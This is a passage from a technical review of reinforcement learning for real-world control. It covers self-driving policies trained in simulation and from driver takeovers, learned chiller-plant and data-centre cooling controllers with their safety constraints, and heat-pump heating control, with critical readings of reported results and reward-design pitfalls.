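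The tests in CARLA used 36 routes of one to two kilometres with fast traffic and staged hazards. The copied model completed none. After fine-tuning, it completed a quarter, and its average progress rose from 21% to 47% of the route. A version that output steering and pedal commands directly, instead of correcting the plan, completed 19%.

The amount of training mattered a great deal. With 10 million samples and small batches, the fine-tuned model's driving score was 12.7, below the original model's 18.4. With 100 million samples and larger batches, it reached 39.9. Fine-tuning with little training can therefore make a policy worse, so it is worth comparing the new policy with the old one.

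The gains were also uneven. On shorter routes that test individual skills, Shi and colleagues compared their method with SimLingo, an imitation-trained model of similar design. When both used the same underlying network, their method gave way successfully 69% of the time, up from SimLingo's 53%, but its success with traffic signs was 68%, down from 83%. The average over all skills hardly changed. All the driving took place in simulation, though Shi and colleagues also tested the model on nuScenes, a set of recordings from real streets that it had not trained on. Its planned paths were closer on average to those of the human drivers than the paths planned by earlier methods. But recorded traffic doesn't react to a plan, and the paper lists transfer to real cars as an open problem.

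### Learning from takeovers

Cars already on the road are another source of rare events, because something may have gone wrong when a driver takes over. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 takeovers from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. One of the researchers lists an address at the Chinese carmaker Changan. Their original model runs on production vehicles with a driver or safety tester ready to intervene.

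Copying the takeovers directly is flawed because drivers often react late and sometimes intervene without need. Ren and colleagues therefore shifted each recorded correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. Some of the shifted paths left the road, so they added 128 alternatives based on the model's own plans. They then trained a second network to score paths. It learned from normal driving which paths resemble what people do, and it learned to give lower scores to what the car did in the six seconds before a takeover. If an alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it replaced that path as the example to copy. This happened for about a third of the samples from those six seconds.

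They tested the updated model in scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, where the surrounding traffic again replayed its recorded movements:

| Success rate | Original model | Copying the takeovers | Copying the selected paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
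| Junctions | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All 587 cases | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The improvement from 70.87% to 81.60% means 63 more successes, and 108 cases still failed. Some categories are small, such as left turns, where successes rose from 20 to 34 out of 47. The listed checks cover collisions, kerbs and valid output, but more than a third of the original takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn. Because every test scene came from a takeover, the results don't show whether ordinary driving stayed as good as before.

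The model copies improved examples instead of maximising a reward by trial, so this is not strictly reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues also tried training the planner directly to raise the score, which is closer to reinforcement learning, and reached 77.34%. They suspect that the planner began producing paths unlike those the scoring network was trained to score, which made the network's scores unreliable.

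Their results for the updated model come from simulation, not the road, but they cite another project, World Engine, as reporting improvements in on-road tests after it trained on dangerous situations generated from fleet recordings. Waymo's 2025 account of its system describes a similar division between training and service, with reinforcement learning in the simulator and a safety review before each release.

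### Rules that the reward leaves out

The team reports that the AXE planner can drive through a red light because the labels used to train it to score paths don't include the state of the lights. The planner may have learned some stopping behavior from the recorded drivers. But at an empty junction, its collision, road-edge and progress scores for a path are no worse when the light is red than when it is green.

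Including a traffic rule in the reward doesn't help if the policy can break the rule without losing points. In the Tartu simulator, a car lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by steering into the oncoming lane and passing the line. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the others occurred because the simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. The simulator penalised a car for touching the line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also counts a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes. Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would remove the benefit of the detour.

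The researchers deliberately left out any penalty at stop lines, because most stop lines in Tartu mean "give way" and a car need not stop on an empty road. They hoped the policy would learn to give way by learning to avoid collisions. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no crashes, but the car with priority gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. When a pedestrian was already walking over a crossing, the policy stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%.

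Some of these rules are hard to write as a reward. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general test of whether a car gave way properly, and they suggest learning such behaviour from recordings of human drivers. Stopping at a red light is easier to enforce, since a safety layer could reject any path that crosses the junction while the light is red, provided the car detects it.

### Traffic that gives way too easily

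Avoiding crashes in the Tartu encounters depended on both drivers running the same policy. A human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait and may not brake. In CARLA's own traffic, where the other cars did not run the Tartu policy, it sometimes pulled out to pass a car and met another coming towards it. Both braked, and then neither did anything to resolve the standoff. In two collisions, the policy failed to give way at a four-way stop.

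More training of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes planners that trained for 100 billion steps, counted over all the cars, and then drove both among copies of themselves and among cars following a simple rule-based model. The planners performed differently in the two kinds of traffic, and more steps did not close the gap. The paper presents Gigaflow's varied reward weights as an effective remedy, although the Tartu policies also had varied weights and still relied too much on others. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the policy for behaviour that is likely according to a model trained on human driving.

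Replayed cars never give way, so a policy that does well only among them may be too timid. Copies of the policy may give way too readily, and a policy that does well only among them may be too bold. Developers can expose both problems before a road test by running the same policy in replayed, rule-based and self-play traffic and comparing the failures.

### How much a crash should cost

A collision rate means little without the distance travelled, because a policy can avoid collisions by barely moving. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained policies with twelve different rewards in the CARLA simulator, among cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. One reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. On the test routes, the policy trained with it travelled an average of 1.5 metres and never reached a destination. Another policy had no collisions and would have ranked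 first by that measure alone, but it covered only 3.6 metres.

If a car earns $g$ points per kilometre, loses $C$ points in a crash and gets nothing for standing still, then driving scores higher than standing still when the car covers more than $C/g$ kilometres between crashes. With 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of 100, training favours a car that crashes every 101 kilometres over one that stays parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this test to published rewards. Even under the most cautious of them, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the study's estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 would score higher than staying parked.

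A much larger penalty for crashing can stop an untrained policy from learning. If a crash loses a million points, a policy that still crashes every ten kilometres scores far better by staying parked, where it gains no experience. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* concludes that the effective penalty generally has to rise as the driving improves. This is another reason to start from imitation, since a policy trained that way can already drive a fair distance and can probably be trained with a high penalty from the start. Lu and colleagues also suggest writing safety as an explicit constraint, but they leave this to future work.

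*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out another weakness of a flat penalty: a car that misses a cyclist by a few centimetres gets the same score as one that leaves plenty of room. Designers can add a penalty that grows as the time to collision shrinks, or make the crash penalty depend on speed. In the Tartu simulator, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is roughly twice that for one at walking pace or below. Lu and colleagues found that their distance-based reward led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each safety event.

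Huang and colleagues object to learning from collisions at all, because a policy has to crash before it can learn from the penalty. They instead use two models during training, neither of which runs in the finished car. The first is a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, and it recognises dangers such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. The second measures how well the description fits the camera image, and the reward then favours a lower speed.

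To test the idea, they removed the collision penalties and trained again. On the test routes, the success rate was 50%, compared with 57% with penalties, and the average number of collisions stayed at 0.20 per route. With ten routes and three training runs, the difference in success rate is too small to mean much. But during training, each run averaged 476 collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and such collisions still occurred in 27% of the last 100 episodes. Two other rewards without penalties did somewhat worse, at 33% and 34%.

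Hitting another vehicle also ended the episode, which acted as a hidden penalty because the policy could earn no more reward. Only the results for pedestrians and two-wheelers, where the episode continued, therefore test learning without a penalty, and a 27% rate does not justify dropping it. The objection to learning from crashes applies to training on real roads, whereas simulated crashes hurt nobody. In a simulator, a designer can keep the penalty, add a graded penalty for near misses, and reject any policy that achieves a low collision rate by staying at the kerb.

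## Running the cooling and heating plant of a large building

A large building often gets its cooling from a central chiller plant. Cold water flows to air handlers, absorbs heat from the indoor air and returns to the chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. The chillers move the heat into a separate loop of condenser water, and pumps carry that water to cooling towers, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. A rule-based controller, which the industry calls the sequence of operations, decides how many chillers, pumps and towers run and chooses their setpoints. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but gives the chillers colder condenser water, so the chillers use less. The best balance changes with the weather and the demand for cooling, and hand-written rules only approximate it.

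*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that made these decisions at two sites. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a provider of building management systems.

### One decision every five minutes

Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running. It then chooses an action with 12 parts. Some are setpoints, such as a chilled-water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C), and others are whole numbers, such as how many pumps to run. The reward is the negative of the plant's energy use. Comfort and safety are constraints instead of terms in the reward, because the team found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who run the buildings.

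The controller searches for an action rather than using a network that outputs one. The software first lists about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every action constraint. Even a coarse grid without constraints would have about 10 million combinations, so the software rules out forbidden values one setting at a time and tries more small changes from the current settings than large ones.

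Ten neural networks then evaluate each combination. They have the same design and training data but started from different random weights. Each network predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 measurements that have limits will reach in that time. For 100,000 combinations, that makes 25 million predictions, and the controller has about a minute to choose. It discards the combinations predicted to break a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.

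The networks retrain every day on all the data collected so far. Luo and colleagues train them on meter readings from the following 15 minutes, which cover only three decisions, instead of using Q-learning. They use no discounting, and they chose a fixed horizon partly because facility managers find it easier to understand.

### How much caution the filter adds

The filter keeps an action $a$ in state $s$ only if

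$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \leq u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions for a limited measurement, $\sigma_c$ is their spread (the standard deviation) and $u$ is the limit. Suppose the water in the main supply pipe must stay at or below 45 °F, the average prediction is 44.2 °F and the spread is 0.5 °F. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter compares 44.7 with 45 and the action passes. With $\alpha = 2$, it compares 45.2 with 45 and the action fails.

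Luo and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, which lets an action with a spread of 0.5 °F pass if its predicted temperature is at most 44.5 °F. If the spread matched the real size of the errors and these followed a bell curve, an action predicted at 44.5 °F would exceed the limit about 16% of the time. Using $\alpha = 2$ would reduce this to about 2%, but the water would have to be half a degree colder, which takes more energy. These percentages are probably too low. The spread measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and ten networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Searching through 100,000 candidates makes this worse, because an action whose temperature the networks underestimate is more likely to pass.

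The controller also uses this spread to choose among the remaining actions. Suppose action A has a predicted power of 500 kW with a spread of 10, and action B has 495 kW with a spread of 30. The controller normally adds the spread, giving 510 and 525, and chooses A. In 5% of decisions, about 14 a day, it explores by subtracting the spread, giving 490 and 465, and picking at random in a way that favours B, because B might use much less power than predicted. Exploratory actions also have to pass the filter, so they stay within the predicted limits.

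### Asking facility managers for the rules

The controller had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future measurements. The team drew them up with Trane and the facility managers, who could easily say whether a particular situation was wrong but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules were complicated; one temperature limit, for example, depended on six other quantities, some measured and others adjustable by the managers.

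Rules that make sense individually can together forbid every action. Suppose one rule forbids changing the chilled-water setpoint by more than 2 °F at a time, and another caps it at 45 °F in humid weather. If the setpoint is 48 °F when the air turns humid, the first rule requires at least 46 °F and the second at most 45 °F. Luo and colleagues found real conflicts when the software failed to produce an action. They traced each conflict to the rules responsible and worked with Trane to change those rules.

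A rule can also be too strict even when it leaves some options on the list. The team found such rules by comparing the learned controller's decisions with the conventional controller's. Several times, the conventional controller had taken an action that the learned one would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. Trane and the team then relaxed those constraints. This seems reasonable where the conventional controller had run the plant that way without trouble, but its past behaviour is weak evidence for settings it never used.

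Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on future measurements. The conventional controller predated the list of limits and nobody had designed it to comply, and the team found that some of the limits were too tight. In one trial, the learned controller met the limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the conventional one. This comparison is useful for judging comfort but less useful for judging the risk of rare damage, which also requires recording how large each violation was and how long it lasted, as a budget in degree-hours does.

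### Two trials on alternating days

One trial was at a university, where the plant cooled several campus buildings. The other was at a plant serving a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learned and conventional controllers alternated daily for three months, so both ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also ran on every day of the week once a fortnight.

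After a handover, the previous controller can still affect the building, for example through colder water left in the pipes. Luo and colleagues therefore dropped two hours of data after every handover, a twelfth of the total. They sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

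This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with last year's bills. The conventional controller was also a fair baseline, because engineers had tuned it while preparing the sites. Luo and colleagues therefore expect larger savings at an average plant.

But the savings may not hold all year. They were larger in cool weather and at low load, when the controller had more choice about which machines to use, and smaller when the plant was close to full capacity. Suppose a controller saves 10% in mild hours and 3% in hot ones. It saves 7.2% on average if 60% of the hours are mild, but only 4.4% in a summer when 20% are. Both trials took place between seasons. Luo and colleagues argue that the varied weather makes the results more likely to apply to the whole year, but their breakdown suggests that a summer trial would have shown smaller savings.

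The savings also grew during the trials. More training data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather could explain this, and the trials were too short to separate these causes. Anyone repeating the comparison should report how many hours the learned controller was switched off. If it hands over control whenever it can't find a permitted action, the conventional controller may be running the plant during the most difficult hours.

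### Damage, lost cooling and drifting sensors

Each start wears a chiller, so one constraint allowed a chiller to switch on and off no more than once every two hours. Switching one off would require a prediction that the others could carry the load for the next two hours, but the controller's networks predict only 15 minutes ahead. Slow underfloor heating poses the same problem. Luo and colleagues solved it by using hand-written rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to set the number of chillers running. The learned part chose the other settings, except the order in which the chillers take turns, which changes only every few weeks.

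If the controller fails, the building can lose its cooling. The main protection was the conventional controller, which ran the plant until an operator switched on the learned one. The conventional controller automatically took over again if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Trane or the DeepMind team could also switch off the learned controller at any time, after which only Trane could switch it back on. The building management system ran its own safety checks on each command and could change the command before it reached the equipment.

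These protections help little if the measurements are wrong. When only one chiller runs, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the main supply pipe should show nearly the same temperature, but in the trials their readings drifted apart. In one case, the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the main pipe's, so a chiller setpoint of 45 °F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F. The networks learned the difference, and the controller chose a setpoint of 47 °F, which brought the main sensor's reading to its limit of 45 °F and saved energy.

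Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement that the controller discovered, which is true if the main sensor was right. But two readings that disagree don't show which sensor is wrong. If the main sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water is really at 47 °F and the filter can't detect the error. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor can also cause trouble, because a setpoint of 47 °F then starts to produce water at 47 °F, while the networks keep predicting 45 °F until they have seen enough new data. Maintenance staff should therefore report every recalibration to whoever runs the learned controller, and the safest course is to return to conventional control until the networks' predictions are accurate again.

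The team found other faults in the data, including stuck sensors, physically impossible readings and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. A mismatch in units could disable a limit without triggering an alarm. For example, water at 10 °C (50 °F) exceeds a limit of 45 °F, but software that compares only the numbers 10 and 45 would accept the reading. The team turned the faults from the first site into a checklist, which made the second site much quicker to check.

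### Logs in which nothing changes

The conventional controller had produced almost a year of records, but it followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed. A network trained on these records can predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, and Luo and colleagues found that their networks often did not use the settings. Such a network scores well in an ordinary accuracy test but is useless for control, because it predicts the same energy use whatever settings the controller chooses.

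They therefore tested whether the networks responded correctly to changes. For each test, they took one recorded moment, changed a single setting, such as a chiller's temperature from 42 to 42.5 °F, and compared the change in predicted energy use with what engineers expected from physics and past data. For example, at a load of 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kW), two chillers use more energy than one, while at 800 tons they use less. The team combined the results for a few dozen such relationships into one score, which became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

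Two changes improved the score. The team gave each group of predictions only the relevant inputs, including the settings with a direct effect. It also trained only on data from the learned controller's operation, discarding about ten times as much data from the conventional controller. The drawback of the second change is that it requires experiments on a working plant, where a five-minute cycle produces only about 300 examples a day. The facility managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks.

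In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on past records instead of experimenting in a working data centre. They built physical knowledge into the model, such as which sensors are near which cooling unit. The policy sets the fan speed and water valve of every air-cooling unit in a server room, or 22 values for a room with 11 units. The reward falls with the cube of each fan's speed, because fan power rises that way, and includes a penalty that grows as the air reaching the servers approaches and passes its temperature limit. In 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy without breaking a limit, but that is only 83 days, so rare faults may not have occurred. Zhan and colleagues compared the policy with other methods in a small test room with 22 servers, because violations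 would be unacceptable in a commercial data centre.

Meta trained its policy in a physics-based simulator, which can also produce weather and loads missing from the records. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the policy has controlled the airflow setpoint in one data-centre region since 2021. It cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average, while temperatures stayed within specification. By the cube rule, a 20% cut in fan energy requires only about 7% less airflow.

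Zhan and colleagues argue that simulators of server rooms are too inaccurate for policies trained in them to work in practice. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, but its policy had a much easier task. It chose a single airflow setpoint and left temperature and humidity to the existing controls, whereas the policy from Zhan's team had to coordinate many units around local hot spots.

### Does Google's data-centre cooling count?

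Google's data centres are probably the best-known example of learned cooling. In a 2016 system, software recommended settings and operators decided whether to apply them, but the operators found this took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced a successor that controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and the software chose the action predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. It rejected actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain, and the local control system checked each command against its own limits. Operators could return to the conventional rules at any time.

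Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12% better at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Both figures are relative to the plant's own past performance, so changes in weather, server load or equipment may account for part of the gain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts criticism that the 40% saving claimed for the 2016 system lacked peer review and reproducibility.

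The announcement doesn't use the term "reinforcement learning", so Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count Google's system as a confirmed case unless a primary source shows that it used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. The 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, comes close to being such a source. They call their core reinforcement learning algorithm "similar to" the one that cooled Google's data centres, and they cite Gamble and Gao. Rawat accepts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning and even describes them as building on earlier reinforcement learning at Google.

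Part of the problem is that "reinforcement learning" has no clear boundary. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018), also from Google, describes a server-floor controller as reinforcement learning "in the wild". The controller learned a model from data and planned with it, so both "reinforcement learning" and "model-predictive control" fit. The Trane controller is also a borderline case, since it predicts the results of possible actions over 15 minutes and picks the best. If it counts as reinforcement learning, Google's 2018 system very probably does too.

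For a safety review, it matters more whether a controller experiments on the equipment and retrains on the results. The Trane controller did both. Google's system also improved as its training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million, but Gamble and Gao don't mention deliberate experiments.

### From trials to lasting service

Meta provides the clearest evidence of long-term use. In 2024 it was extending its controller to other existing data centres, and its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) describes the method as no longer an experiment and scaled to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. It doesn't give the number of sites, and the savings it quotes still come from the pilot. The result doesn't cover most of Meta's newest data centres for AI, which use liquid cooling.

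Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, uses learned controls at several sites. Benitez (2026) writes in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* that they work "on the principles of reinforcement learning", making small changes to air temperature and humidity and repeating those that save energy. A gateway blocks any change outside the safe range and sends the model feedback to avoid similar ones. This feedback is similar to the penalty for corrections in safety-layer training. Technicians don't approve individual changes. The company reports saving 900 MWh a year in Frankfurt, an average of 103 kW. In May 2026, it was still evaluating a wider rollout.

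The percentages below aren't comparable between systems, because they refer to different parts of the cooling equipment. If supply fans used a fifth of a site's cooling energy, for example, cutting fan energy by 20% would reduce the total by only 4%.

| System | What it controls | Reported saving | Latest status described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Chiller plant, apart from the number of chillers | 9% and 13% of plant energy | Two three-month trials |
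| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and valves in a server room | 14–21% of cooling energy | 2,000 hours of experiments |
| Gamble and Gao | Data-centre cooling | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | In service at several sites in 2018 |
| Meta | Airflow setpoint | 20% of supply-fan energy in the pilot | In service in air-cooled data centres in 2026 |
| Benitez | Air temperature and humidity | 900 MWh a year at one site | In service at several sites in 2026 |

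Long-term operation matters because a plant keeps changing after a trial ends. Mineral deposits and dirt make chillers less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores their efficiency at once. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that learned controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed, and that evidence from deployments has lagged behind the algorithms. Rawat likewise describes the Trane work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

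The early trials in offices were small. Luo and colleagues cite one that controlled a single room and another that controlled one floor. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) gives a reason to treat results at that scale with caution. One possible cause of overestimation is that when a controller saves energy by cooling one floor less, heat flows from that floor to the floors above and below, and their equipment has to work harder. A meter on the test floor records the saving but not the extra work. The Trane trials avoided this problem by measuring the whole plant.

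The same method could run a heating plant with boilers or large heat pumps, but a district heating system would need predictions that extend further ahead. If hot water travels through the pipes at one metre per second, it takes 83 minutes to reach a customer five kilometres away. Neural networks that predict only the next 15 minutes would therefore predict that lowering the supply temperature saves energy without making anyone cold. The designer would have to extend the predictions to several hours or leave the supply temperature to hand-written rules, as Luo and colleagues did with the number of chillers.

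## Heating a home with a heat pump

The chiller plants had facility managers and dozens of sensors, while a home may have one thermostat and residents who are unlikely to notice that a sensor has drifted. The residents may also be old or ill, and floors and walls can take hours to respond to a change in heating.

A heat pump moves heat from the outdoor air or the ground into the heating water, and it needs more electricity when the water has to be hotter. Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, give a formula for the heat delivered per unit of electricity:

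$$\text{COP} = \eta\,\frac{T_{\text{water}}}{T_{\text{water}} - T_{\text{outdoor}}}$$

with temperatures in kelvin and $\eta$ about 0.45 for a modern air-to-water unit. On a day at 0 °C, this gives 4.0 for water at 35 °C and 3.2 for water at 45 °C, so the hotter water takes about 25% more electricity for the same heat.

The usual controller is a heating curve, a rule that sets the water temperature from the outdoor temperature, for example 30 °C on a 10 °C day and 40 °C on a −10 °C day. The curve doesn't account for afternoon sunshine, so on a cold, bright morning it puts more heat into the floor than the room will need. A learned policy could use the weather forecast to supply less heat on such mornings.

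### Hazards and their thresholds

The World Health Organization's 2018 housing guidelines give 18 °C as a safe indoor temperature in cold seasons and note that vulnerable people may need warmer rooms. Mulayim and colleagues, who tested a learned controller in an occupied house, banned setpoints below 17 °C and wrote that this kept the house from reaching unsafe temperatures. But 17 °C is below the guideline, and a limit on setpoints can't keep a room warm if the heat pump breaks. A home with a frail occupant also needs an alarm that sounds when the measured room temperature drops too low.

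Rooms can also get too hot, and closing the valve doesn't remove heat already in the floor. An older WHO report found no demonstrable risk to healthy, sedentary people between 18 and 24 °C.

Hot-water tanks add the risk of Legionella, bacteria that cause severe pneumonia and can multiply between about 20 and 45 °C. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises storing hot water at 60 °C or above. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Demand Response of Domestic Hot Water Buffers* (De Somer, Soares and colleagues, 2017) describes a Dutch trial that let the tank's target temperature vary between 45 and 55 °C, limits chosen for comfort. A policy rewarded for saving energy can earn more reward by keeping the tank at the bottom of such a range. A timer that the policy can't cancel should therefore heat the tank to 60 °C regularly, with a mixing valve to prevent scalding.

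Damp is easy to miss because a reward based on temperature and energy doesn't include it. Building standards commonly assume that mould can grow where the humidity at a surface stays above 80%. If a room is at 20 °C and 50% humidity, the humidity at a wall corner reaches 80% when the corner cools to about 12.6 °C. Letting a spare bedroom cool makes its walls colder but removes no moisture.

Frequent starts and stops, known as short cycling, wear out a heat pump's compressor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) tried up to twelve decisions an hour in simulation and found no substantial improvement over two, so they settled on two. This reduces the opportunities for short cycling, but only a minimum running time in the heat pump's own controls can rule it out.

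The internet connection can also fail. Mulayim and colleagues lost about seven days of operation in roughly a month to five interruptions, caused by faults in outside software interfaces or the measuring system. A lost command can spoil the training data. If the software records a setpoint of 20 °C but the thermostat stays at 18 °C, the model learns that a setpoint of 20 °C leaves the house cold. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data. The thermostat should also return to its own schedule if it receives nothing for a set time.

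### From a simulated house to a real one in Madrid

Manjavacas and colleagues followed one controller from simulation to an occupied house. They started with a simulated semi-detached house in Stockholm's climate, with five zones and a floor circuit in each. The policy could control the water temperature (25 to 45 °C), the valves, or both. During training, they varied the weather and changed room setpoints at random between 19 and 21 °C, with a comfort band of 1 °C either side. The reward was

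$$r = -\omega\lambda_P\frac{P}{\sqrt{1+C}} - (1-\omega)\lambda_C\,C$$

where $P$ is the heat pump's power, $C$ the average number of degrees by which the rooms lie outside their bands, $\omega$ the weight on energy, and the $\lambda$'s bring the two terms to a similar scale. When rooms are on average 3 °C outside the band, the square root halves the energy penalty, so the policy can heat harder when the house is cold.

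They compared four learning algorithms. When the policy controlled both the water temperature and the valves, TQC, a relative of SAC, did best, with an average violation of 0.30 °C and an average power of 343 W. SAC controlling only the water temperature did about as well, with 0.32 °C and 317 W. They still chose full control, partly because the real house would not have the simulator's automatic valve control and partly to test how much a policy could handle. Where a house already has working room thermostats, leaving the valves to them is simpler and reduces the number of ways the policy can fail.

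The largest violations came at the start and end of the simulated season, when the sun heated some rooms more than the policy could allow for. Manjavacas and colleagues point out that these periods may be shorter in practice, because real occupants choose when to turn the heating on and off. They also tested the policy, without retraining it, in draughtier versions of the simulated house with worse windows and walls. Average violations stayed near 0.1 °C in most cases and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst, but energy use rose in every case.

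Next, they built a simulated copy of a three-storey house in Madrid with seven zones and raised $\omega$ from 0.5 to 0.75. One simulated bedroom fell as much as 2 °C below its lower limit in the coldest months. The reward may have contributed because it averages over the seven zones, so one bedroom that is 2 °C too cold adds only 0.29 to $C$. A designer who cares about the coldest room could add a separate penalty for it.

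| | Stockholm house | Copy of the Madrid house | Real Madrid house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Simulated | Simulated | Measured |
| Period | Whole heating seasons | Whole heating seasons | 24 March to 5 April 2026 |
| Comfort | 0.30 °C outside the band on average | One bedroom up to 2 °C too cold | One zone briefly too warm, by less than 1 °C |
| Compared with | Other learning algorithms | Other learning algorithms | Nothing |

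The team made several corrections to the simulator before running the policy in the real house, where it received no further training. The house had no sensors for two of the policy's inputs, so the team retrained the policy without them. Outdoor humidity and sunshine differed from the weather file, and steam from showers spread through open bathroom doors, so the team added both effects to the simulation. Indoor humidity was one of the inputs that most influenced the policy, so a long shower could otherwise have changed the heating.

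During the test, the water temperature stayed around 34 °C and the rooms were mostly comfortable. When it got too warm, the valves were already closed and the sun was heating the rooms. Wi-Fi caused more trouble, because metal cabinets around the valve relays weakened the signal. A relay that lost its connection could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later. The occupants sometimes changed a setpoint repeatedly when the floor didn't respond at once.

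The test covered only thirteen mild spring days, so it can't show how the controller performs in a January cold spell. It also had no baseline, so it didn't measure any saving. Manjavacas and colleagues write that they validated savings against traditional controllers in simulation, but their reported results only compare learning algorithms with one another.

### Constrained learning in the I4B simulator

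Zhang and colleagues built I4B, a free simulator that models a house using three temperatures: the room, the walls and the water returning to the heat pump. They used it to test constrained learning on an older, poorly insulated house and a newer one. The policy trained for 10,000 simulated days and set the water temperature every 15 minutes to keep the room at 20 °C. A controller was acceptable if its deviation averaged no more than 0.05 °C over a year (1.2 degree-hours a day) and never exceeded 2.5 °C.

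Their preferred method, CSAC-LB, uses a penalty that steepens as the policy goes over its violation budget. With $x$ as the predicted excess over the budget and $\mu = 10$, the penalty is flat while $x$ is below zero. Just above zero it has a slope of

$$\frac{1}{\mu\,(1-x)}$$

which is 0.1 at first and 1 at $x = 0.9$. From $x = 0.99$ onward the slope stays at 10. Unlike a purely logarithmic penalty, it therefore doesn't need a safe first policy. The method also trains two networks to predict violations and uses the more pessimistic one.

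The table gives annual electricity use in kWh, averaged over three training runs for the learned controllers. "Fails" means the controller broke at least one of the two comfort limits.

| Controller | Older house | Older house, noisy sensors | Newer house | Newer house, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAC-LB | 3,652 | 3,608 (fails) | 1,178 (fails) | 1,312 |
| SAC with a fixed penalty of 2 | 3,803 | 4,017 | 1,433 | 1,569 |
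| SAC with a multiplier | 3,452 (fails) | 3,584 (fails) | 852 (fails) | 797 (fails) |
| CPO | 19,724 | 24,269 | 30,900 | 27,564 |
| Predictive control | 3,451 | 4,450 | 1,186 (fails) | 1,819 (fails) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CSAC-LB gives the best balance of comfort and energy, but it meets their own limits in only two of the four tests, the same number as predictive control. The plain penalty meets the limits in all four tests but uses 4 to 22% more electricity than CSAC-LB. Based on this table, the plain penalty is the better choice when the limits must be met. A tuned penalty was also enough for comfort in the Brussels house.

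CPO's results also cast doubt on the comfort measure. In the newer house, CPO used 26 times as much electricity as predictive control and still scored a deviation of zero. The measure is supposed to count deviations in both directions, but a house heated that much could hardly have stayed at 20 °C. Overheating therefore seems not to have counted, so a controller that passed these tests could still make a home too hot.

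### Promising flexibility to the grid

A heat pump can help the grid by using less electricity for a few hours, because the house stays warm for a while. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) added a safety filter that makes sure the house meets the grid operator's request. Each morning, the operator may ask the house to use between 70 and 130% of its usual energy during a window of up to ten hours.

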